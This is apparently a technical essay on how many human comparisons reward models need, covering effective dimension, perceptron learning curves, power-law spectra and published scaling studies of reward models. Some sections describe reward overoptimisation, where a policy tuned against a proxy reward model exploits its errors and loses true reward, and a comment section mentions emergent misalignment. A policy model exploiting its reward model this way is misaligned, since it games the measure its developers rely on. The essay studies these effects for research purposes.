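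Suppose a reward model has 4,096 features and the variance of the k-th direction is k^(−1.5). The effective dimension is then about 48 at λ = 0.01, 210 at λ = 0.001 and 810 at λ = 0.0001. If every direction had variance 1, the effective dimension would be above 4,000 at all three values of λ. So the number that replaces d depends on the amount of data as well as the spectrum.

### Why uneven variance is not enough

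An uneven spectrum doesn't by itself reduce the number of comparisons needed. If we divide one feature by 100, logistic regression without a penalty makes that feature's weight 100 times larger and ranks every pair as before. The same holds for any stretching or rotation of the features, so for an unpenalised head, d is the number of directions with nonzero variance.

A penalty changes this by discouraging large weights, so the student makes little use of low-variance directions until it has a lot of data. This reduces the number of comparisons needed if the judges' preferences depend mainly on high-variance directions. If the judges care about something that rarely varies in the data, the penalty delays learning it.

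Low-variance directions also stay poorly determined. With 100,000 comparisons at β = 1 and no penalty, the standard error of a direction's weight is about 0.007 if the direction has variance 1 and 0.7 if it has variance 0.0001. On pairs like the training pairs, the two errors affect the predicted reward difference equally, because feature differences in the second direction are 100 times smaller. But if a policy later produces responses that differ by a full unit in that direction, the predicted reward difference will be off by about 0.7, which is nearly as large as a typical reward difference.

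If feature differences have zero variance along some direction, more data of the same kind can't determine the reward along that direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates this with 200 small grid worlds, each with two features. Optimal behaviour narrowed the possible rewards to a thin wedge in some layouts but left a large region open in others. The paper attributes this to the directions of the feature differences each layout produced, not the amount of feedback.

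### Exact curves for correlated features

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, proved exact learning curves for Gaussian features with any correlations. The teacher may even use different features from the student. Their fixed-point equations need two numbers for each principal direction, its variance and how much the teacher relies on it. The boundary error is still an arccosine:

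boundary error = arccos(C)/π,

where C is the correlation, across new pairs, between the reward differences that student and teacher assign. If all directions have the same variance, C is the overlap R. Otherwise, high-variance directions count more.

Real networks don't produce Gaussian features, so Loureiro and colleagues tested how much this matters. They generated images with a network trained on CIFAR-10, labelled them with a second network and extracted features with a third. The theory closely predicted the error of logistic regression on these features. It failed on real CIFAR-10 photographs with their real labels (animal or not), where the student's scores deviated from the predicted distribution, especially in the tails.

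The theory correctly predicted the squared error of ridge regression on real images, because that error depends only on variances and correlations, but it mispredicted the share of those images that were misclassified. A reward model classifies real text, so it is closer to the cases where the theory failed. The theory might therefore give the wrong learning curve even with a perfectly measured spectrum.

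One of these experiments also shows how much the width can overstate d. Loureiro and colleagues trained a network with 2,352 features to sort pictures of clothing into items worn above and below the waist. By the end of training, the features varied in only 380 directions. Using 380 as d would lower the noise-free prediction for a 5% error from about 21,000 examples to 3,300.

### How a power-law spectrum flattens the curve

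The variances often fall roughly as a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k^(−b). *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls this the standard testbed for learning curves in high-dimensional regression. For the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports a close fit with b = 1.35 between the 11th and 200th directions, but cautions that slopes depend on the fitted range. According to a derivation in *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), training can also change the exponent.

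Under a power law, the student keeps finding new directions worth learning. Suppose it learns the first k and ignores the rest. Ignoring the rest leaves an error proportional to k^(−s), where s is large if the teacher relies mostly on the leading directions. Learning k directions from n noise-free examples adds an error of about k/n. The best k balances the two, so it grows as n^(1/(1+s)), and

boundary error ∝ n^(−s/(1+s)).

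Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions*, derived this exponent for the maximum-margin student from the exact equations. They found s = b·min(ρ, ½), where ρ measures how well the teacher lines up with the high-variance directions. With b = 1.5 and ρ = ½, the error falls as n^(−0.43), so halving it takes five times as much data, rather than the twice as much it would take with a fixed d.

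They also estimated b and ρ for several sets of images, and the predicted slopes agreed very well overall with the errors of trained classifiers. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Task | b | ρ | Exponent of the error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s and 1s | 1.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 6 times as much |
| T-shirts and coats | 1.72 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 12 times as much |
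| Animals and means of transport | 1.51 | 0.07 | 0.095 | 1,500 times as much |

The three spectra are almost equally steep, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty because their labels line up with the spectra differently. A developer who measures only the spectrum of feature differences therefore misses the more important factor, which is where human preferences lie within that spectrum.

Noise flattens the learning curve further. In simulations with Gaussian noise added to the teacher's score, Cui and colleagues found that the label error above its floor eventually falls as n^(−b/(1+b)). That excess is proportional to the square of the boundary error, so for b = 1.5 the boundary error falls only as n^(−0.3). Halving the boundary error then takes about ten times as much data, compared with four times for a fixed d.

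Regularisation also becomes essential, because with infinitely many features and too small a penalty, the error of a ridge classifier stops falling. Cui and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the classifier uses the low-variance directions to fit the labels.

Rare situations can produce a power law too. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner that meets the k-th most common situation with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+g)). After n examples, the chance of meeting a situation it has not yet mastered falls as n^(−g/(1+g)), so when g = 1, halving that chance takes four times as much data. A reward model may face both problems, because some qualities of a response vary little and others rarely decide a comparison.

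### Do preferences use only a few directions?

To look for preferences directly in the spectrum, Luo and colleagues applied PCA to feature differences from about 550,000 comparisons, using reward models built on Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B. They then used each principal direction as a reward head without further training. With Gemma, the first direction alone ranked 73.5% of RewardBench correctly, compared with 73.3% for a head trained on the same data. With Llama, the figures were 86.9% and 86.2%.

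They also tested the first 100 directions on narrower qualities such as humour and scientific rigour. Most of the directions that did best on some quality came before the 40th. For user-friendliness, the best Gemma direction scored 79.8% and the trained head scored 50.6%. Choosing the best of 100 directions inflates the score, but probably not by this much, because the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 64% on 80 pairs.

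The first direction may have succeeded because the features came from models that developers had already trained to separate preferred from rejected responses. That training could easily stretch the features along the reward direction, in which case PCA would find the old reward again. The results also varied by subject. When Luo and colleagues weighted the 100 directions to suit each part of RewardBench, ordinary chat relied mainly on the first few, but the weights for safety were spread more evenly, so ten directions might be enough for chat but not for safety.

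*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) gives more extreme but weaker evidence. Chaudhury copied internal activations from a tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into the untuned version and measured how much more strongly the untuned version then favoured the preferred responses. Copying only four principal components of one layer's activations had nearly the full effect. However, the experiment used one pair of models and 80 comparisons, and the paper reports the variance in those components as about 15% in the text but as a ratio of 0.986 in a table. Even if four components carry the effect of tuning, a learner might not be able to find them from a handful of labels.

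### Fitting a person from five answers

If a network already supplies a list of useful reward directions, personalising it means finding only how to mix them. Luo and colleagues gave direction i the weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / ∑ⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ is its Bradley-Terry loss on a few comparisons from the new user. With 100 directions and five comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0% for Gemma and from 84.4% to 93.1% for Llama.

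On the perceptron curve, reaching 10% error takes 4.1 noise-free comparisons per dimension, so five comparisons could fit about one free weight, not 100. The formula can work with five comparisons because it favours directions that already rank the user's comparisons well, rather than fitting the weights freely. With only three comparisons, the results were unstable, and using fewer directions sometimes worked better.

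Random directions helped too. For Gemma, the better of two kinds of random heads reached 84.8%, most of the way to 90.0%, possibly because a random weight vector responds mostly to the features that vary most and so picks up the leading directions without PCA. The "users" in this test were categories of comparison, such as humour, not individual people. Fitting someone who wants jokes in some answers and rigour in others would presumably take more than five comparisons.

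### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong forum post, cites both papers to argue that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels. On this view, the inconsistency of human preferences is encouraging, because lossy compression would produce it.

The argument rests on a bound by Abbeel and Ng for learning from an expert's demonstrations. If the expert's reward has k features, it is enough to observe

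m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

demonstrations. The post sets the tolerated loss ε to 0.1 and the chance of failure δ to 0.05. For γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, the bound is 21 billion demonstrations for k = 1,000 and 120 million for k = 10. The author concludes that we are doomed if values have 1,000 dimensions and may have a chance if they have ten.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound gives a number that is sufficient but may not be necessary. For comparisons, which are a different kind of data, the perceptron formulas give 8,800 at d = 1,000 without noise and 196,000 at β = 1. Existing datasets already reach that size. Having fewer dimensions does reduce the data needed, roughly in proportion, but 1,000 dimensions would not make learning hopeless.

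The post also proposes a test, which is to collect comparisons on value-related questions and track how well they predict the next answer. Accuracy should level off somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, up to constant factors. For ten dimensions, the author expects this to happen at around 150 comparisons, but expresses little confidence in the numbers.

At β = 1 and d = 10, the perceptron theory predicts that 150 comparisons leave accuracy about 3 points below its ceiling, and that another 150 add only 1.6 points. The curve could well look flat after that, although the boundary error would still be about 18%. With 100 dimensions, reaching the same 3-point gap would take 1,500 comparisons, so the test could be used to distinguish 10 dimensions from 100. But this assumes that the learner starts with the right ten features. A learner that starts with 2,048 features, and no reason to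 favour any of them, must first find out which ten matter.

In the comments, one reader cited emergent misalignment as further evidence. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. One or a few directions inside the network often control this, which suggests that the network represents morality compactly. Another reader objected that such a direction only points to an understanding of goodness that the network already has. A network probably also has a direction for "elephant", but a single number couldn't explain elephants to an alien.

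The first reader conceded much of this and said the model's conception of goodness is in its weights, but doubted that it takes up very many of them. The objection is right that values are complex, but the number of comparisons needed depends on how much the network still has to learn after pretraining. If it has already learned what honesty and kindness are, the comparisons only have to settle how much each one counts, and d can be small. A small d then depends on the network as much as on people, and it helps only if the network's concept of honesty is close enough to ours.

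### Letting the data choose d

Some theories don't use a dimension. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result by Pukdee and colleagues in which the amount of data needed depends on the margin between the responses to be ranked and on how well the comparisons connect them. Using this result requires estimating both quantities, which may be no easier than estimating d.

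A developer who already has some comparisons can instead estimate d from the flip rate. If 5% of rankings change between 25,000 and 50,000 comparisons, the remaining boundary error with noisy labels is also about 5%. At β = 1, that error corresponds to 196 comparisons per dimension, so d is about 50,000/196, or 255, regardless of the network's width.

Repeating the check on a quarter of the data tests whether d is fixed. If it is, the flip rate between 6,250 and 12,500 comparisons should be 10%. A flip rate of 7.6% would imply a d of only about 147 for the smaller dataset. If d grows with the data, as it would under a power-law spectrum with b = 1.5, a forecast that keeps d at 255 would be too optimistic about the next 50,000 comparisons.

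The inferred d depends on β. At β = 2, the same 5% would imply a d of about 750. But the developer can forecast how fast the error will fall from the slope of the flip rates alone, without knowing d or β. The choice of d matters most before anyone has collected data, when the defensible range runs from about a hundred to several thousand.

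## What do the measured curves of reward models look like?

The perceptron theory predicts that boundary error follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of −1 for noise-free labels and −1/2 for Bradley-Terry labels. Researchers have trained reward models on 600 to 26 million comparisons, but they mostly report accuracy, test loss or the quality of the responses the model selects. The theory predicts a different curve for each of these.

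### The predicted slopes

The table gives the slopes for large α. Best-of-N means drawing N responses to a prompt and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

| Quantity | Slope, noise-free labels | Slope, Bradley-Terry labels |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | −1 | −1/2 |
| Label error above its floor | −1 | −1 |
| Test loss above its floor | −1 | −1 |
| Reward lost in best-of-N | −2 | −1 |

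The last row assumes Gaussian features. A student with overlap R then gains R times as much from best-of-N as the teacher would. The fraction of the gain lost is 1 − R, which is about θ²/2 when the angle θ between student and teacher is small.

At β = 1, the Bradley-Terry loss starts at 0.693, the loss of a model that guesses, and can't fall below a floor of about 0.60. The whole learning curve therefore spans less than 0.1 and looks almost flat on a logarithmic axis.

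When α is small, the theory predicts that accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Solving the equations for β = 1 shows that each doubling of the data between 1 and 8 examples per dimension adds a little over 2 percentage points. Going from 16 to 32 adds about 1.1 points, and going from 64 to 128 adds only 0.3, so the predicted curve levels off as the data grows.

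### A large reward model in place of the judges

Measuring boundary error requires knowing how the teacher ranks every pair, and human judges can't provide that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran a teacher-student experiment with real networks, replacing the judges with a "gold" reward model whose scores count as the truth. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. The labels had no noise because the gold model always preferred the response it scored higher.

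The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As they optimised harder, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They described this with two formulas. Let s be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so s is about 2.4 for N = 1,000. The gold score, measured from its starting value, is

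s(a − b·s) for best-of-N, and s(a − b·log s) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-N formula peaks at s = a/(2b). The researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to N = 60,000. A perceptron student with Gaussian features would never show the fall, because its gold reward is always R times the teacher's. Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

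The gold model is a convenient teacher, but it isn't a good substitute for human judgment on every question. One of their example questions is what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With N = 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

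### No clean law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. They also found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller fall, but they wrote that the trends with data size were "not as cleanly described" and gave no formula.

Their clearest finding about data was a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Larger proxies generally improved faster after that point, but they didn't reach it much earlier. (The researchers mention that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be specific to their setup.)

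The researchers tested whether 2,000 comparisons allow too few training steps by comparing four passes through them with a single pass through 8,000.

| Training data | Test loss | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Repeating the data did not improve the gold score, while new data improved it a lot. This agrees with the perceptron theory, in which only new labels can shrink the version space.

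The threshold doesn't agree with the theory. A perceptron has no threshold, because even its first few labels reduce the loss in proportion to their number. Four times as much data should therefore give about four times the improvement, but the measured improvement grew 5.4 times. The discrepancy is modest and comes from only two dataset sizes, but we would expect a discrepancy in this direction if the network had to find useful features before it could learn much from the labels.

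Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If so, test loss would usefully summarise the effects of model size and data, and a developer could measure it without training a policy.

### 600 to 300,000 comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) studied data size. The MIT team used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained all the layers of their proxies, which were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

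The full dataset contained 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts taken from people's conversations with chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each prompt, and these were paired up to make the comparisons. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, so one with 600 comparisons covered only two prompts.

They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, applying best-of-N with many values of N and recording the highest average gold reward. To model how this peak depends on the number of comparisons n, they fitted formulas of the form a + b·f(n), with free constants a and b, to ten dataset sizes. The table shows R², the share of the variation that a formula explains, for four of the ten conditions. "Tilting" is an idealised form of reinforcement learning that makes responses with high proxy scores more likely instead of picking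 a single winner.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noise-free, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noise-free, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten conditions, √(log n) fitted the curves with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, clearly better than √n or n. It was only marginally better than log n, and for the 0.6B proxies with noisy labels, log n fitted slightly better. Statistical tests favoured √(log n) over log n for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but couldn't distinguish the two formulas for the 0.6B proxies.

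In the noisy condition, where Bradley-Terry sampling altered about a third of the labels, the growth with n had the same general shape, but the points scattered more around the fitted line. The team suspects that a clean pattern requires more data when the labels are noisy.

### Why choosing among known responses gives √(log n)

The team derived the formula from a model that has almost nothing in common with a perceptron. In this model, each response in a large pool has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of the pool is suitable as answers. The comparisons involve at most 2n different responses. The labels carry no information about the others, so the best guess for each of their rewards is the average.

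A policy can therefore only improve on the average by choosing a response that appears in the data. About 2pn of these suit any given prompt, and the best of k Gaussian numbers is roughly √(2 log k) standard deviations above average. The policy also can't move further from its starting point than its KL budget K allows. Together, these limits give

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

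The team also proved that a policy can come close to this bound. They take √(2n) responses and compare every pair once, which uses at most n comparisons. Noise-free labels then give the complete ranking, and with noisy labels one can rank the responses by the share of comparisons each won. When n and K are large, the bound is at most about √2 times what the best response in this set achieves.

The bound grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If 1% of responses suit each prompt, it is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. Reaching 8.3σ would take about 6 × 10¹⁶. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log n. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one may let the policy exploit the proxy's mistakes.

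A perceptron student scores every response with the same weights, so one comparison also affects its scores for responses that nobody compared. If a judge prefers a polite response to a rude one, the student will score other polite responses higher too. The student can eventually rank every response correctly, and the gain from best-of-N then stops growing with n.

Real reward models do generalise in this way. The MIT team tested their proxies on prompts and responses that weren't in the training data, and the proxies still picked good responses. In the selection model, this could only happen if the new responses somehow counted as the same ones seen in training. The team describes p as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts, but p is a stand-in for generalisation, which the model doesn't explain. The good fit shows that √(log n) is a useful formula, but it's weak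 evidence for the selection model behind it.

### Would a perceptron have fitted as well?

The team compared √(log n) with only three other simple formulas. A perceptron's gain from best-of-8,192 is about 3.8R standard deviations, where R depends on n/d. If d is about 16,000 and the labels are noise-free, a straight line in √(log n) fits the perceptron's calculated curve with a coefficient of determination of about 0.97 at ten dataset sizes spaced like the team's.

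The perceptron curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near 1, but ten points over this range are too few to distinguish it clearly from a straight line. The two smaller proxies have a measured R² of 0.99, higher than the perceptron's 0.97, so the perceptron probably doesn't describe them correctly. The 4B proxy's measured R² matches the perceptron's, at 0.97. With d = 4,096, the perceptron curve would bend much earlier and its R² would be only about 0.88, so the data count against a perceptron of that size.

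Peak gold reward is also a poor measure of how settled the boundary is because, like accuracy under noisy labels, it levels off while the boundary is still moving. At an overlap of 0.99, the perceptron gets 99% of the possible reward from best-of-N but still misranks 4.5% of random pairs.

Two features of the design make the results for small datasets hard to interpret. More comparisons always meant more prompts, so the results combine the effects of having more labels and more varied labels. The team also trained each proxy for one pass in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset gave one training step and the largest gave 500. The additional steps could account for part of the growth in gold reward, although Gao and colleagues found that extra passes didn't help in their setup.

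### Twelve thousand runs with fixed features

The experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* match the perceptron's assumptions more closely. The researchers used the language model Gemma-2B to turn each response into a fixed feature vector, then trained only a small three-layer network on those features and the preference labels. Each run needed so little computation that an ordinary processor could handle it. They did more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models, scored by gold reward models.

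Raising β from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. The Gaussian calculation gives 40% and 5.5% for the same values, so it predicts the label noise in these datasets quite well. The experiments with β = 1 used training sets of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons and measured the gold reward from best-of-500.

With 2,048 features, these datasets have between 2.4 and 20 examples per dimension. The theory predicts that the overlap rises from about 0.55 to 0.89, so the gain from best-of-500 should grow by about 60%. The researchers didn't test such a prediction because they mainly wanted to compare training methods.

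In these experiments, a simple classifier usually did better than a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and it improved more consistently with more data. The classifier looks at one response at a time and predicts whether that response won its comparison. The Bradley-Terry network was better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

This is surprising, because the theory predicts that logistic regression is close to optimal for a linear reward. That prediction holds only with a well-chosen penalty on large weights, and the researchers used the same settings in every run, so the Bradley-Terry network may have overfitted the noise. A developer who uses the theory to choose a sample size but keeps the default settings might therefore need considerably more data than it predicts.

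### Accuracy on human labels

Human labels provide no gold score, so researchers usually report accuracy on held-out comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) estimated that each doubling of its dataset, up to about 65,000 comparisons, raised accuracy by 1.1%.

The Anthropic researchers who wrote *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a similar trend in 2022. They trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters for a single pass, so accuracy during training shows the effect of dataset size directly. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the helpfulness data, they summarised the results as

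accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point and doubling the size of the model adds 0.5. The same team found that the summarisation data followed no simple trend.

A formula like this can't hold forever, since accuracy would eventually exceed 100%. Perceptron theory predicts that it should fail long before that, because the gain per doubling shrinks as accuracy approaches its ceiling. If a perceptron already close to its ceiling gains 1 point from one doubling, the next should add only about half a point, and the one after that a quarter. If the effective dimension grows with the data, as it does under a power-law spectrum with b = 1.5, the gain shrinks by about a third each time instead of by half.

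The data may not be precise enough to show the difference. The standard test set had about 7,000 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points, so a drop in the gain from 1 point to half a point would be easy to miss. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team still saw accuracy improve at 2.9 million comparisons. That is hard to explain with a fixed dimension of a few thousand, because at 4,096 dimensions and β = 1, doubling the data to 2.9 million would add only about 0.07 points.

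In the Anthropic results, the agreement between crowdworkers and researchers implies a β of 1.4, which would put the ceiling at about 72%. But the fitted formula already gives 72% at 80,000 comparisons for a model with 100 billion parameters, and the trend hadn't clearly flattened. One explanation is that the crowdworkers shared habits that the researchers didn't. A reward model can learn such habits, and the largest one did agree with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. The disagreement between the two groups would then partly reflect a difference between two teachers, and the crowdworkers' labels would be less noisy than a β of 1.4 suggests.

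### The same models on four datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained the same four language models on four public datasets in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, which is also the source of the summarisation and Llama 2 figures. (This is a different Shen from the one who compared rules for choosing pairs.) The improvement depended strongly on the dataset. Accuracy on SafeRLHF rose by 2.4% to 4.7% with each doubling of the data, more than on the other three. Larger models gained less from each doubling.

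The datasets also differed in how much of the data a model needed to get close to its final accuracy. A model needed only 10% to 25% of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset to reach 95% of its final accuracy, but at least half of those in SafeRLHF.

The perceptron theory predicts that, with 140,000 comparisons and β = 1.4, a student with 2,048 features should reach 95% of its final accuracy after about 11% of the data, and one with 4,096 features after about 18%. Both numbers lie within the measured range. This is encouraging, but many curves that rise quickly and then level off would pass the same test. The researchers also trained whole networks, which the prediction doesn't cover.

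The remaining 75% or more of the comparisons were still useful. For the student with 4,096 features, the theory predicts that the boundary error falls from about 20% at 18% of the data to 9% at 100%. More than half of the wrong rankings therefore disappear during the part of the curve that looks almost flat.

### What flipped labels do

Shen and colleagues next reversed a random share of the training labels. Accuracy hardly changed until they had reversed 30% to 40%. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and most kept more than 90%. The researchers call the datasets extremely "noise invariant".

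The theory is consistent with the accuracy but not with the invariance. When β = 1, reversing 30% of the labels at random cuts the Fisher information per label to about a seventh, so the student learns as if it had about a seventh of the data. How much accuracy it loses depends on where it is on the learning curve.

| Examples per dimension | Accuracy kept | Boundary error, original labels | Boundary error, 30% reversed |
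|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 35% |
| 100 | 97% | 7% | 17% |

At 100 examples per dimension, reversing 30% of the labels lowers accuracy by 3% but more than doubles the number of misranked pairs. A developer who ignored label quality because accuracy fell so little would end up with a much worse decision boundary.

Shen and colleagues also noticed that with more reversed labels, the predicted probabilities move towards 50%, while the predicted winner usually stays the same. Random reversals affect a perceptron in the same way, because they shrink its weight vector but don't turn it in any particular direction. Mistakes that all favour one kind of response would be far more harmful, because they would turn the boundary.

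### More comparisons or better ones?

For tasks outside the training data, the choice of dataset mattered more than its size. Shen and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench and found that adding more data from the same source often didn't help and sometimes made results worse. On safety questions, training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

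The experiments with fixed features show a similar effect when the number of labels stays the same. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt, ranked them, and compared the middle two. Even with 40,000 such comparisons, the reward models often failed to improve the policy's responses. Reward models trained on comparisons of the best and worst responses worked well. This fits the theory, in which labels for similar responses carry little information.

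*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest study of quantity and quality. The Skywork team collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and selected 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs according to a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The team repeated this eight times, each time looking for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

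The team tested the effects of data quantity and quality separately, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced a model no better than the starting model. With filtered pairs, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, already beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

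Random noise alone can hardly explain why 12 million pairs brought no improvement. If 45% of the labels were wrong at random, each label would still carry about 1% of the information of a noise-free one, so together they would be worth around 120,000 noise-free labels. More likely, many of the labels were systematically wrong or reflected preferences that the benchmarks don't reward. The team also found that reversing the labels of pairs they had discarded, and adding those pairs back, improved the model further. This can only help if more than half of the reversed labels were originally wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

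In a smaller experiment, they tested how much the annotators' working conditions matter. The score is an average over several benchmarks.

| Data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting dataset | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs that people checked without help | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs checked with notes on the task and on what to look for | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs checked under the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

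The three groups of pairs were similar, and models trained on them before the pairs were checked differed by at most 0.6 points. The difference between the first two methods could therefore be due to chance, but the full protocol clearly helped. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

The starting network also matters. On the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3 and one built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8. The two have about the same number of parameters, so neither the amount of data nor model size explains the gap. Any formula that predicts performance from the number of comparisons alone will miss differences of this size.

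### Fifteen million votes from a forum

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, looked for scaling laws in a much larger set of human judgments. They took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for a single pass over these pairs and tested them on other datasets.

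The results depended on the type of test. On pairs where the worse response contained a deliberate error or missed the question, the test loss fell as a power law for models of every size. On questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics and coding, larger models followed a power law on more of the tests, while smaller ones showed little or no improvement. On tests of people's subjective preferences, the loss had no clear trend.

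The theory suggests two possible reasons for the flat curves. The first is that disagreement between people puts a floor under the loss, perhaps around 0.6, which leaves almost no room to improve. When a question has a right answer, the labels are nearly noise-free and the loss can keep falling towards zero, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The second is that the forum's voters and the test's judges are different teachers, so a student that learns the voters' preferences perfectly will still misrank a fixed share of the judges' pairs.

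Wang and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. They found that their models became more neutral about style as they trained on more data, while some of the subjective tests reward longer or more elaborate responses. In that case, a flat curve is weak evidence that the boundary has settled, because the model may still be learning quickly in ways that don't help on that test.

They also compared different forums using 800,000 comparisons from each and the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks.

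| Source | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 66.1% |

With the amount of data held constant, changing its source changed accuracy by 15 to 17 points. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% and 75.0%, almost as well as one trained on the whole site, so StackExchange can't be a good source because of its variety of subjects. A perceptron with fixed features could behave this way if the same few directions, such as correctness and relevance, decide the rankings in mathematics and in other subjects.

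Training on the forum data also prepared the models for later training. The team went on to train them on ordinary preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons, and the forum data helped most when this second dataset was small. We would expect this if the first stage had already moved the student close to the right boundary.

One observation doesn't fit the theory's smooth curves. After about 12.6 million comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped, and its gradients briefly became very large. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model learned a more general way to represent preferences. They describe it for only one training run, so it could also have been an accident of optimisation. A perceptron with continuous weights and fixed features has no such jumps, so if the effect is real, it has to come from a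 change in the features.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies fits a perceptron learning curve to a reward model or plots boundary error against the number of comparisons, although the gold-model experiments had everything needed for such a plot.

One could test this directly, with little compute, by taking fixed feature vectors, labeling the pairs with a gold model, and training a linear head on datasets of increasing size to see whether boundary error falls with the predicted slopes. If the slopes are shallower but still constant, a power-law spectrum is the likely cause. If boundary error stops falling at some level, the gold model's reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. Repeating the test while training the whole network would show how much of the difference comes from learning the features.

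## What changes when the network also learns its features?

Most of the predictions so far assume that the features are fixed and that training only changes how the head weights them. But developers usually train many or all of a reward model's layers, which changes the features too. In theory, this can change the learning curve so that, as the amount of data grows, the error stays almost level for a long stretch and then drops.

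Hidden layers also let a network learn rules that a perceptron can't, such as the earlier preference for responses that are either brief or well sourced but not both. A network can represent this preference with two hidden units. One activates when a response has at least one of the qualities and has a positive output weight, while the other activates only when the response has both and has a negative output weight.

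### When all hidden units learn the same thing

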